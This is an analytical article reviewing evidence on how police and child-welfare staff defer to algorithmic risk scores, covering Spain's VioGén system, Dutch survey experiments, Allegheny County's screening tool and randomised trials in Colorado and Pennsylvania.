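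The police knew more about Stefany González Escarraman, who told them in 2016 that her husband had punched and choked her. They interviewed her for about five hours, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. A judge refused her a restraining order, citing the rating and her husband's clean record, and about a month later he stabbed her to death. In 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess the risk adequately. López-Ossorio and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis that lists past strangulation among the strongest predictors of such homicides. Her case looks more like automation bias, by both the police and the judge, but nobody recorded what either would have decided without the rating.

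### The 2025 overhaul

In January 2025 the government announced a major overhaul after questions about the system's effectiveness, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The new rules for VioGén-2, set out in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), took effect on 30 June. They abolish the "negligible" rating because some women who received it later suffered serious attacks. The lowest rating is now "low", which the ministry defines as the risk facing the average reported victim, rather than the average woman in the general population.

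The rules are also meant to improve the information behind each rating. Officers must seek several sources and mark as few questions as possible "don't know", and they have up to 72 hours to finalise the first assessment. They must reassess extreme cases within 72 hours, high-risk cases within seven days and medium-risk cases within 30. For low-risk cases the limit is 60 days if a court order is in force and 90 if not. Officers still cannot lower a rating. The software does not learn from new cases or adjust its own cut-offs.

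### What 95% acceptance can show

Eticas takes the 95% figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, so it cannot describe the current questionnaire. The developers' book shows that police used an earlier version until September 2016. Route Fifty's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) took the figure from Eticas. Officials gave The New York Times the same number in 2024 without saying what period it covered, so they may have been repeating the old one.

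Eticas concludes from this figure that officers are "delegating their agency onto the system", but the figure alone doesn't show that. Suppose officers rated every woman without seeing the software's rating, and their rating matched it in 90% of cases, was higher in 5% and was lower in 5%. Because the rules only let officers raise the software's rating, they would keep it in 95% of cases without deferring to it at all.

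Automation bias is only one possible reason that officers accept a rating. They may also have nothing better to go on. Some officers handle more than 100 victims each, according to a police union, and a young officer on a night shift may know little beyond the answers he has just typed in. In that case, following the formula could be reasonable, because formulas have often matched or outperformed experts. Other officers may disagree with the rating but lack the time to justify a change, or fear blame if they depart from the software.

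The simplest way to separate these explanations would be to have officers record their own rating before seeing the software's. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, recommends working in that order anyway. If the two ratings nearly always matched, officers would seldom be deferring to the software. If officers often switched to the software's rating, the ministry could check which rating had predicted better, after allowing for the effect of protection.

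Reviewers who did not know how a case ended could check for automation bias by searching the file for evidence, available to the officer at the time, that contradicted the rating. Comparing busy and quiet days at the same station would help to isolate the effect of time pressure. Eticas cites a 2020 report that officers relied more on the ratings as the pandemic added to their workload, but the increase could have had other causes. Another test is whether officers raise ratings more often for women just below the cut-off for a medium rating than for women far below it. Officers who use their own judgement should do so, because women just below the cut-off have more risk factors on the whole.

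### A teacher, a score and a contrary report

Dutch police, by contrast, dropped a tool that predicted who would become violent, partly because it was unclear whether officers still used it, according to NL Times' *Police no longer use algorithm that predicts who will become violent* (2023). Experiments on Dutch citizens and civil servants have tested deference under more controlled conditions.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, asked participants to imagine sitting on a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 for predicted performance. The researchers randomly told participants either that an algorithm had produced the scores or that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

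The scores and the written evaluations always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, had a positive or mixed written evaluation, while one of her colleagues had a negative evaluation and a higher score. Participants counted as following the score if they let the lowest scorer go.

| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
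| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most participants in every group dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. Citizens followed the algorithm's advice about as often as the consultants' advice, while civil servants followed the algorithm's significantly less often. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore found no automation bias, which they defined as following an algorithm more readily than equivalent human advice.

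It is less clear that the participants gave the score the right weight. Someone who believed the claim of 95% accuracy had a strong reason to follow it, so the results could reflect too little deference rather than sound judgement. The researchers also didn't include a group that saw no score, which would have shown how much the score affected decisions. In the first study, participants with the algorithm's scores dismissed the lowest scorer (11.5%) about as often as the third teacher (11.2%), who had neither the worst score nor the worst evaluation, so the algorithm seems to have had little influence.

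### When advice fits a stereotype

The second study also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more often when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. The lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan surname for half the participants and a Dutch surname for the rest. The researchers analysed the choices of the 792 participants of Dutch descent and found that 12.3% followed the score against this teacher when the surname was Moroccan, compared with 8.6% when it was Dutch.

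The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.04), which the researchers had planned in advance. Most of it came from participants who thought consultants had produced the scores. In that group the shares were 12.9% and 6.2%, compared with 11.6% and 10.6% in the algorithm group. The study was too small to show whether the two groups really differed. It is some evidence that people follow advice selectively, but little evidence that they do so with algorithms in particular.

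The pattern reversed among civil servants, who followed the score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher 5.0% of the time and against the Dutch teacher 8.3% of the time. The survey went out in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used a learning algorithm to pick out high-risk benefit claims for manual checks, and nationality was one of its criteria. Officials wrongly accused families, many with dual nationality, of fraud. They demanded repayments that could reach tens of thousands of euros, and some families went bankrupt.

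Human review did not protect these families. The Dutch data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory, so the scandal is not a clear case of automation bias. Officials may have deferred to the algorithm, shared its bias, or both.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants warier of algorithms and of ethnic discrimination. A third of participants mentioned it when asked for an example of algorithm use by public bodies. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between algorithm and consultants was smaller and not statistically significant (6.9% against 8.8%). But they had not tested any civil servants before the scandal. Professional training or a wish to look unprejudiced in a survey from a panel with government links could also explain the difference from citizens.

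### From a survey to a police station

The school board task made it easy to resist a bad score. Participants saw the contrary evidence beside the score, had no other cases waiting, and had to choose somebody. A Spanish officer has to find the contrary evidence himself, and if he does nothing, the software's rating stands. Participants also risked nothing by ignoring the score, whereas an officer who wrongly keeps a rating may leave a woman without protection.

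The two sets of results are also compatible, because every case in the experiment contained a conflict and a police station may see few. If Spanish officers found strong evidence for a higher rating in 5% of cases and acted on it every time, they would resist the software as readily as the Dutch participants did and still accept 95% of its ratings.

Participants also made only one decision with a score they had never used before. In the flight simulations that revealed automation bias, people worked with an aid that was usually right. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that deference could grow as officials gain experience with systems that perform well. Spanish police were sceptical of VioGén at first, according to officials who spoke to The New York Times, but later treated it as part of everyday work. A survey of the same officials over many decisions, with feedback on how each case turned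 out, would better test whether deference grows with experience.

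## The child abuse hotline score in Allegheny County

Researchers know more about deference in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, than in Spain, because they have records of what hotline staff decided before staff had scores, and because a software fault later gave staff wrong scores. The county, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the tool as the first automated risk model in child protection. Vaithianathan led the team that built it, and Putnam-Hornstein was a member.

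### From the call to the decision

Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate every report that alleges abuse as state law defines it. A county may dismiss other reports, most of which allege neglect, and the tool affects only these. They made up 85% of the reports that Rittenhouse and her colleagues studied.

A call screener records the allegation and searches a county database for the people involved. The database links child protection records with those of the courts, the jail, public mental health services and other agencies. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that a call and its paperwork take 25 to 35 minutes on average. The screener then runs the tool. For each child in the household, the model estimates the chance that a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. It uses the linked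 records of everyone named in the report, but not their race. The software converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and displays only the highest. Other things being equal, a household with more children is therefore more likely to get a high score.

The screener sees a label instead of a number when the score is at either end of the scale. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives the rules in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). If the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, the default is to investigate. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is to dismiss the report. The county added the second default in November 2018, when its criteria were narrower and covered about 4% of reports.

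A supervisor can override either default, but only dismissing a high-risk report requires the supervisor's explicit approval. The county originally called the high-risk label a "mandatory screen-in", but supervisors overrode about a quarter of these screen-ins, according to the department's summary of an early study. Investigators and caseworkers never see the score, so it cannot directly influence whether they ask a court to remove a child.

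### Removal as a stand-in for harm

Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a page on the county's website, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". But the model predicts removal from the home, as a proxy for harm. A child is removed only if someone reports the family, an investigator finds danger and a judge agrees. The model therefore can't learn from harm that nobody discovered, and if investigators or judges treat some families more harshly than others, it learns to predict that harsher treatment.

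The first version also predicted whether a child whose report was dismissed would be reported again within two years, and displayed whichever score was higher. The county dropped this target because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. For example, a hostile relative can phone the hotline repeatedly. The other target, removal from the home, requires a court order.

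Removal is also uncommon. In the data Rittenhouse and colleagues used, 5.4% of the reports that screeners could dismiss led to a removal within three months, as did 9.2% of those they chose to investigate. A high score is therefore a reason to look at a family, but it is not evidence that the allegation is true.

Screeners often judge whether a child is safe, rather than the two-year risk that the score predicts. Those who spoke to Rittenhouse and her colleagues said they decided this mainly from the child's age and the allegation. A screener might override a high score because the call is about a trivial matter, while still accepting that the family's two-year risk is high.

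In the most direct accuracy comparison the department cites, researchers including Putnam-Hornstein tested a similar model in California against a checklist that caseworkers fill in by hand. Of the 7% of children the model rated riskiest, 75% later entered foster care, compared with 50% of an equally large group picked by the checklist. This is good evidence that a model can outperform a checklist, but Allegheny County had no checklist before 2016, so its model had to improve on screeners' own judgement.

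### When the scores were wrong

The fault was in the database queries that the software ran while the screener waited. Some returned zero when the true answer was higher, so a family with several earlier reports could appear to have none. Most of the resulting errors made the score too low. The county did not fix the problem until February 2019. Screeners did not know about it, but they could still open the original records, which were correct.

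De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the scores the model should have produced. They first checked whether screeners used the tool. Among reports that warranted a high-risk flag, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. Screeners' decisions had become closer to the model's recommendations, though screeners did not follow all of them.

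Screeners and supervisors investigated 66% of all reports that displayed a high-risk flag, but 57% of those that displayed one in error. This nine-point difference is weak evidence that staff could spot false alarms. In a longer follow-up with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova counted only 41 mistaken flags, and a rate of 57% among 41 cases has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. In the follow-up, staff also seemed to investigate wrongly flagged reports more often than similar reports without a flag, and the extra investigations seemed less likely to lead to help for the family. That would be automation bias, but the sample was too small to be sure.

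The evidence is much stronger for scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The extra investigations appear to have been justified, since more than half of the underscored families were accepted for services after an investigation, compared with 15% of the others.

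Screeners could have done this without noticing that a score was wrong. The fault mostly kept the score from reflecting facts that were in the records, so a screener who relied on the records and ignored the score would have made the same corrections. The errors were also not random, so underscored families may have stood out in other ways. After adjusting for the allegation and other case details, Cheng and Chouldechova found a smaller gap, with screeners 12 percentage points more likely to investigate an underscored report than one that correctly displayed the same score.

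Among reports that deserved a flag, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. Yet investigations of such families rose when the tool arrived, which is hard to explain if the score made no difference in those cases. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most of the displayed scores were still fairly high, and only 10% were off by more than five points. They also suggest that the tool may have led screeners to pay more attention to family history in general, which would have changed their decisions even when the score was wrong.

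### Senior and junior screeners

De-Arteaga and her colleagues wondered whether screeners coped with the fault because they had learned the job without a score. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with 28,736 reports handled between December 2016 and December 2019. They compared 11 senior screeners, who had worked at the hotline before the tool was introduced, with 16 juniors hired afterwards and 49 temporary staff.

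For otherwise similar reports, each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by 0.8 percentage points among seniors and 1.1 among juniors. Across the whole scale, from 1 to 20, that adds up to about 15 percentage points for seniors and 21 for juniors. At a typical score, juniors were also about 6 percentage points less likely to investigate. Temporary staff followed the score about as closely as seniors did, which counts somewhat against the idea that experience protects against deference.

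Juniors agreed with the score more closely than seniors did, but Cheng and Chouldechova found no significant difference in how the two groups handled reports whose scores were too low because of the fault. They had no reliable measure of which children had been maltreated, so they could not say which group made better decisions. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which might explain some of the difference in investigation rates.

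Screeners had reasons besides trust to agree with the score. In interviews summarised by the Department of Human Services, some said they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. Screeners also had little chance to learn when to trust the score, because they were not routinely told how cases turned out.

### The racial gap

About 13.5% of the county's residents are Black, but around half of the reports that screeners can dismiss involve a Black child. The county investigates a larger share of these reports than of the others. Four analyses compare this gap in investigation rates before and after the county began using the tool, and three of them also estimate what the gap would have been if the tool had made every decision.

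Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, considered a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. The county has never proposed this, but some critics fear that the county might automate decisions to save money. Shortly before the paper appeared, county staff told the researchers that the data contained errors, including faulty identifiers for some children. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated all the analyses with corrected data in an *Extended Analysis* of the paper. The table gives the percentage-point difference between the shares of Black and white children or reports investigated, except that Fogliato and colleagues compared reports involving Black children with all other reports.

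| Analysis | Before the tool | Staff with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, original data | 11.3 | 9.0 | 20.0 |
| Stapleton and colleagues, corrected data | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | 7.6 | – |

In all three estimates in the last column, staff reduced the disparity in the tool's recommendations. The first two overstate the reduction because the imagined policy would also investigate more families. In the corrected data, it would investigate 58% of children, whereas staff investigated 50% of Black children and 43% of white children. When Fogliato and colleagues kept the number of investigations fixed, staff reduced the gap by 6 points instead of 11.

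Staff did this partly by discounting old records. In a 2022 blog post for GroupLens, a research group, a researcher on the study quotes a worker who set aside a parent's prison term from ten years earlier because it "has nothing to do with what's going on today". A model that counts criminal records can't determine whether a record is relevant to a particular allegation.

It is less clear whether the tool narrowed the gap that existed before 2016. The corrected data show almost no change, and Fogliato and colleagues found none. Rittenhouse and colleagues, who had the longest run of data (79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019), found that the gap shrank by 3.3 points. Among reports with the highest scores, where the default to investigate usually applied, a gap of 9.2 points shrank by 6.0. The narrowing across all reports partly reversed in later years but lasted among those with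 the highest scores.

They also studied removals, using abuse reports as a comparison group because the county investigated all of them with or without the tool. The racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, from 3.5. This estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

A smaller gap does not necessarily mean that the county investigated Black families less often. In the corrected data, the share of Black children it investigated fell from 50.5% to 50.2%, while the share of white children rose from 42.7% to 43.1%. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the tool led the county to investigate white children at high risk of removal whom it would previously have missed.

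The paper discloses that two of its three authors helped build the tool, still work with the county and have interests in a data analytics company, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised trial of a similar score in Colorado, provides some confirmation for low-scoring children. The county's 2024 summary relies on an earlier draft of the Rittenhouse paper, in which the gap among the highest-scoring reports fell by 83%, compared with 65% in the published version.

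### Did decisions become more accurate?

The county hired two Stanford researchers to evaluate the tool. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children reported to the county before it began using the tool with about 34,000 reported afterward. It counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county then took further action or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. By this measure, accuracy rose, but the gain faded over time, and faster for Black children. Decisions to dismiss a report may have become slightly less accurate. The county changed its rules on home visits at about the same time, which makes the tool's own effect harder to isolate.

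Their second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2023), covered a later version of the tool. The county reports that staff now investigated fewer low-scoring children and many more high-scoring ones. It also reports that the racial gap in removals disappeared and the gap in investigations fell by a third, but neither change was statistically significant. The post-tool period was October 2019 to March 2021, which included the first year of the pandemic.

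Rittenhouse and colleagues counted two kinds of error. In the first, staff dismissed a report and a court removed a child within the next six months. In the second, an investigation substantiated no allegation.

| Share of reports | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed, then removal: white children | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Dismissed, then removal: Black children | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigated, nothing substantiated: white children | 21.7% | 17.8% |
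| Investigated, nothing substantiated: Black children | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Both errors became less common for both groups. The share of investigations that substantiated nothing rose among abuse reports, which the tool did not affect, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the improvement. The first measure misses any harm the county never learned about.

It remains unclear whether the tool predicts better than the staff who use it. Cheng and colleagues originally found that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, while staff using it were right for 46.5%, judged by the outcomes the tool was built to predict. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. They also questioned the test, because staff were not trying to predict those outcomes.

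Partial deference seems to have worked reasonably well here. Staff investigated more of the families the model rated riskiest, and errors fell. Their own judgement also limited the damage from the fault and from the model's racial disparities.

### Whose records count

Many of the model's inputs come from a family's contact with public agencies. A parent who gets mental health treatment through a public programme leaves a record in the county's database, but one who pays a private therapist may not. According to Liu and colleagues, Gerchick and colleagues objected in 2023 that such records partly measure poverty, so the tool could bring more scrutiny to families because they are poor. The tool's creators replied that the accuracy gained from the records might justify using them. Gerchick and colleagues answered that this is a value judgement on which people could reasonably disagree.

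Both sides may be right about the facts. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite evidence that poverty itself raises the risk of maltreatment, so records that reflect poverty could improve the predictions and still place most of the burden of investigation on poor families. Fogliato and colleagues estimated that if the tool decided alone, the county would investigate 65% of reports from neighbourhoods where at least a fifth of households are poor, and 54% of reports from elsewhere. Staff using the tool investigated 58% and 57% respectively, compared with 66% and 61% before the tool was introduced. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the score than to the decisions staff made with it.

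The second version of the model, introduced in November 2018, dropped one contested input, receipt of public assistance, and added birth records, according to Cheng and colleagues. It still used court and jail records and past reports to the hotline. Using past reports creates a risk like the one in predictive policing, because a call that uncovers no abuse may still raise the family's score the next time someone calls about them. Liu and colleagues mention reports of legal scrutiny over the tool's use of information about disability.

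A family would struggle to contest a score. Even the screeners in the interviews did not know which records the model used or how much each counted, and some reran it with slightly different details to try to work this out. If trained staff with access to the records did not detect a fault that lasted about two and a half years, a parent would have little chance of finding an error in one score.

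The department's main reply is that it does not use the score after the decision to investigate. This is a good answer to the fear that an algorithm takes children away, but an investigation is a serious intrusion and, according to the tool's own documentation, can harm families. The county also points to an ethical review by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who found the tool appropriate largely because it was more accurate than earlier approaches.

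The department describes seven discussion groups in which parents, lawyers and social workers were mostly negative about such tools. They worried about surveillance and bias, thought the money would do more good if given to families, and wanted affected families to have more say in how agencies use predictions. The department considers many of these concerns unjustified and notes that the participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. That evidence is relevant to the concern about bias but not to whether families should have more say.

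## Randomised trials of child risk scores in Colorado and Pennsylvania

The studies of Allegheny County compare different periods or different kinds of report, so other changes may explain part of what they found. Randomised trials avoid that problem. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran one in a large, unnamed Colorado county and describe it in *Better Together?*. Other researchers ran trials in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, and Douglas County, Colorado.

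### Scores for some families and not others

In the unnamed county, the hotline passes most reports to a team of about five social workers, which meets the next weekday morning. The team hears the allegation, looks up the family's history and decides together whether to send an investigator. Teams send one for about 30% of reports, compared with about half nationally.

Vaithianathan's research centre built the county's tool using the Allegheny model as a template. It predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, mostly from the household's past contact with child protection, and does not use the new allegation. Its AUC was 0.76. The score summarised information, nearly all of which workers could already look up.

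The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Software randomly assigned each mother to have scores shown or hidden, and her children kept that status if someone reported them again. Callers reported 42% of the children again during the trial, so without this rule teams would have seen many children's scores at one meeting but not at the next. Teams did not have to consult the score, but they wrote it down in 73% of the cases where they could see it.

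### Fewer injuries

Grimon and Mills measured the effect with statewide hospital records, which, unlike foster care placements, do not depend on decisions by child protection staff. They combined five measures into an index of harm: urgent visits, injuries, emergency visits that ordinary care could have prevented, deliberate injuries and diagnoses of maltreatment. In the February 2026 version of their paper, they report that injury admissions were 21% lower and the harm index 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams could see scores. The overall investigation rate did not change.

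An earlier version reported that injury admissions fell by 29%, from 0.21 to 0.15 per child (95% confidence interval about 6% to 51%), and that the harm index fell by 0.061 standard deviations. The researchers limited these estimates to the 3,431 children reported in the trial's first year because later cases left little time for hospital visits to occur. This is a sensible reason, but they had not specified the restriction in advance. For all 4,681 children, the earlier version reported a fall in the index of 0.049, statistically significant only at the 10% level. The newer figure of 0.05 is very close to this, so a change of sample may explain the revision.

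A small number of badly harmed children account for much of the average effect. In the earlier version, access to scores cut the share of children in the worst 1% of the harm index from 1.6% to 0.5%, or about 20 fewer children. Each child in that group was at least 2.6 standard deviations above average, so avoiding 20 such cases would account for nearly half of the fall in the index, and more if the cases were severe. Grimon and Mills value the benefit at $5 million, against costs of about $280,000 over two years, but they reach that value by counting each of the 20 as a case of maltreatment prevented.

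Hospital visits for cancer and COVID did not fall, which suggests that families were not staying away from hospitals for fear of another report.

### Better choices without deference

On average, these teams did not defer to the scores. They investigated children with high scores no more often than teams without scores did.

Teams with a score chose different families to investigate. Among the children that teams dismissed, later harm was 0.074 standard deviations lower when the team had a score, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children investigated when the team had a score, compared with 6% when it did not. The investigators did not have access to the tool.

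Grimon and Mills suggest that because the score summarised a family's file, which can be long and disorganised, workers could think harder about the new allegation and about what had changed at home. In support, they found that the reduction in harm occurred almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the team's notes contained a question mark or the word "unclear". With scores, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody also rose from 59% to 63%, and the share with words about time, such as "new" or "prior", rose from 65% to 69%.

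The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the fall in injuries. Grimon and Mills first searched the notes with two automated methods and found no pattern, then chose groups of words that fitted their theory. Meetings did not become significantly shorter. The researchers also cannot rule out that seeing any number on the screen, whatever its value, would have reminded teams to consider the family's history.

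The estimates also imply that investigations have a large effect. Random assignment gave the two groups of children about the same average risk at the start. If the dismissed children, who made up 69% of the total, were 0.074 standard deviations safer with the tool, then the investigated children must have started out about 0.16 worse off than those investigated without it. Yet the overall results imply that they ended up about 0.03 better off. Investigations with the tool would therefore have had to reduce harm by about 0.2 standard deviations more per child than investigations without it. For comparison, children in the group without the tool who entered foster care had an index only 0.34 higher than the rest. Investigations could have had such a large effect if teams sent investigators to the families who could benefit most, but chance may have inflated the estimates.

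### Would following the score more closely have helped?

The trial could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires an investigation of some allegations regardless of the score and forbids one when the allegation falls short of abuse or neglect. Grimon and Mills used the children whose teams had no score to estimate what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% with the highest scores.

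Where the team and the algorithm would have made the same choice, the researchers used the child's actual outcome. Where only the team investigated, they assumed the child would have been no worse off without an investigation, which favours the algorithm. Where only the algorithm would have investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits. For any realistic benefit, children did better when teams decided with the score than they would have under the algorithm alone. But the difference was not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that there is no sign automation would have been better.

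They also considered a milder rule, under which teams would have to investigate every child with a score of 20. The children with that score whom teams without scores dismissed went on to have a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so those teams had been missing a vulnerable group. When teams could see the score, the harm index of such children was 0.44 lower (p = 0.07). Compulsory investigation might therefore have helped a county whose teams had no scores, but for teams that already had them, it would have added little benefit and increased investigations by a fifth.

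Following the algorithm alone would also have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams investigated without it. Teams that weren't shown the scores were 43 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-median score than another child with a below-median score. This gap almost disappeared when teams saw the scores. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. The reduction was not statistically significant in Grimon and Mills's preregistered analysis, which used the full 1 to 20 scale.

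### How far to trust the Colorado result

The registered plan listed the types of hospital visit but not how to combine them. Grimon and Mills tried several ways, and most gave similar results. When they recorded whether each type of visit had happened, instead of how often, the estimate was about the same size but no longer statistically significant.

The random assignment also had errors. A software error overwrote the status of 238 children, and the researchers excluded them. The attempted repair moved 80 others from the group without scores to the group with them. It also gave large sibling groups with no recorded mother a better than even chance of having scores, so the researchers adjusted for family size. Under the least favourable assumption about children whose status had changed, the fall in the harm index was 0.047 and not statistically significant.

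The tool's developers had a stake in the outcome. Vaithianathan's centre did the randomisation and supplied the scores, and the trial is part of a research programme she and Putnam-Hornstein lead. However, Grimon and Mills did not build the tool, a Princeton University centre funded the work, and the hospital records came from an outside body. The trial is good evidence that the tool did not make children less safe, and moderate evidence that it made them safer.

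### Northampton County

Officials in Northampton County did respond to high scores. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) report a randomised trial there that covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. The trial tested the use of scores in investigations, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. When supervisors had a score alongside the usual records, more of the children at highest predicted risk entered foster care or received services, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and they found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

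A fall in reports is weaker evidence of safety than a fall in injuries. A teacher or neighbour has less reason to report parents whose child now lives elsewhere, whether or not the move was good for the child. Foster care is far harder on a family than an investigation, and reports could fall even if some of the children could have stayed safely at home. If high scores prompted extra placements, any score that predicts placement would look more accurate, as with arrests in predictive policing.

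### What workers in Douglas County said about the scores

Researchers in Douglas County recorded the meetings where teams discussed scores. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see the score and told those teams to form an initial view before looking at it.

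Workers said so when the score matched their view and moved on, but they usually explained away a score that didn't. The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score, and in both the team moved towards investigating. In one, a score of 16 led a team to look again at cuts that might have come from either abuse or scratching. In the other, a team had dismissed an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a worker asked the colleagues handling that case to look into the new allegation. Teams discussed some of the 207 reports without a score, so the share of scores that changed a decision was somewhat higher than two in 207.

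Workers had some sound reasons for dismissing scores. One team set aside a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them, and workers often pointed out that the model did not take the current allegation into account. Other reasons were mistaken, such as expecting parents' criminal records to raise the score when this model did not use them. Eiermann and colleagues saw workers look for flaws in scores they disagreed with, but never in a score that supported the team's decision.

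The screen also showed the predicted chance of foster care at each score, but workers talked only about the score itself, a number from 1 to 20. Grimon and Mills saw the same thing in their county. The score is a rank, with each step meant to cover about a twentieth of children, but it is easy to misread as a probability. In the unnamed county, a score of 1 meant a predicted chance of foster care below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. Reading 15 out of 20 as a 75% risk would overstate the risk about fivefold.

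Scores near the middle frustrated the Douglas teams. One worker called a score of 12 a "very neutral number", and another thought such scores were useless. A team could have agreed on a probability above which it would investigate, but none did.

Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether reports with higher scores were more likely to be investigated, and found no significant association. With so few reports, the test could have missed a substantial association. The result is compatible with the odds of investigation being three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1.

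The wider Douglas trial, by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, also found small effects. Teams with scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk families, which fits the two changed decisions in the transcripts. Their discussions were slightly shorter. The pandemic disrupted the trial and left it too small to detect effects on children. The county also randomised by team and day, so a family reported twice could have had a score for only one of the reports.

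### Morning and afternoon meetings

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied another large western county, where the case management system could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They report that teams with the tool investigated fewer low-risk families and sent more of the families they investigated to a less intrusive form of assessment. Decisions about high-risk families hardly changed, and the effects faded over time even though teams consulted the tool more often.

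This is weak evidence. According to the abstract, the study compares the gap between morning and afternoon decisions before and after the tool arrived, but the discussion of limitations says that unreliable timestamps made this design impossible. Morning and afternoon teams also handled somewhat different kinds of report. In one of the paper's analyses, teams investigated high-risk families about 5 percentage points more often when the score was available, which contradicts the main finding. Vaithianathan was evaluating a type of tool she had helped develop, although a strongly biased developer would be unlikely to report small and fading effects.

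The study also tested whether labels influence decisions. The screen sorted scores into five coloured risk categories, so two families with almost the same predicted risk could get different labels. Teams investigated more often just above the line between orange ("high") and red ("very high") than just below it. But they investigated less often just above the line between "very low" and "low", and the other two lines made no difference. The red label plausibly had a real effect, but with four lines tested, the pattern could also be due to chance.

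### Why the results differ

| Place | Who saw the score, and when | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Colorado county | Teams, before they deliberated | Fewer injuries, same investigation rate |
| Northampton County | Supervisors, alongside the case records | More placements and services for children at highest risk |
| Douglas County | Teams, after they had formed a view | Slightly more investigations of high-risk families |
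| Unnamed western county | Morning teams, during the meeting | Fewer investigations of low-risk families (weak evidence) |

The two Colorado trials conflict less than they seem to. Eiermann and colleagues looked for decisions that a score had reversed and found few. The same search in the unnamed county might also have found few, because teams there investigated high-scoring children no more often when they had scores. The benefit came from which families the teams chose to investigate, and only a large trial with data on children's later health could have detected it.

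When the team sees the score may also matter. In the unnamed county, a worker read out the score after the allegation and before the team deliberated. In Douglas County, the team saw the score after its discussion, when it already had a view to defend. Forming a view first, as Agudo recommends, may guard against automation bias. But if a score helps mainly by directing attention, a team that sees it after the discussion has little chance to benefit. A trial that randomly varied the order could settle which works better.

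Hotline teams have to judge whether one report describes abuse or neglect, and a family's history often has little bearing on that. In Northampton, supervisors were instead deciding how closely to watch a family or what services to offer. History may be more relevant to those decisions, which would give supervisors more reason to act on a high score.

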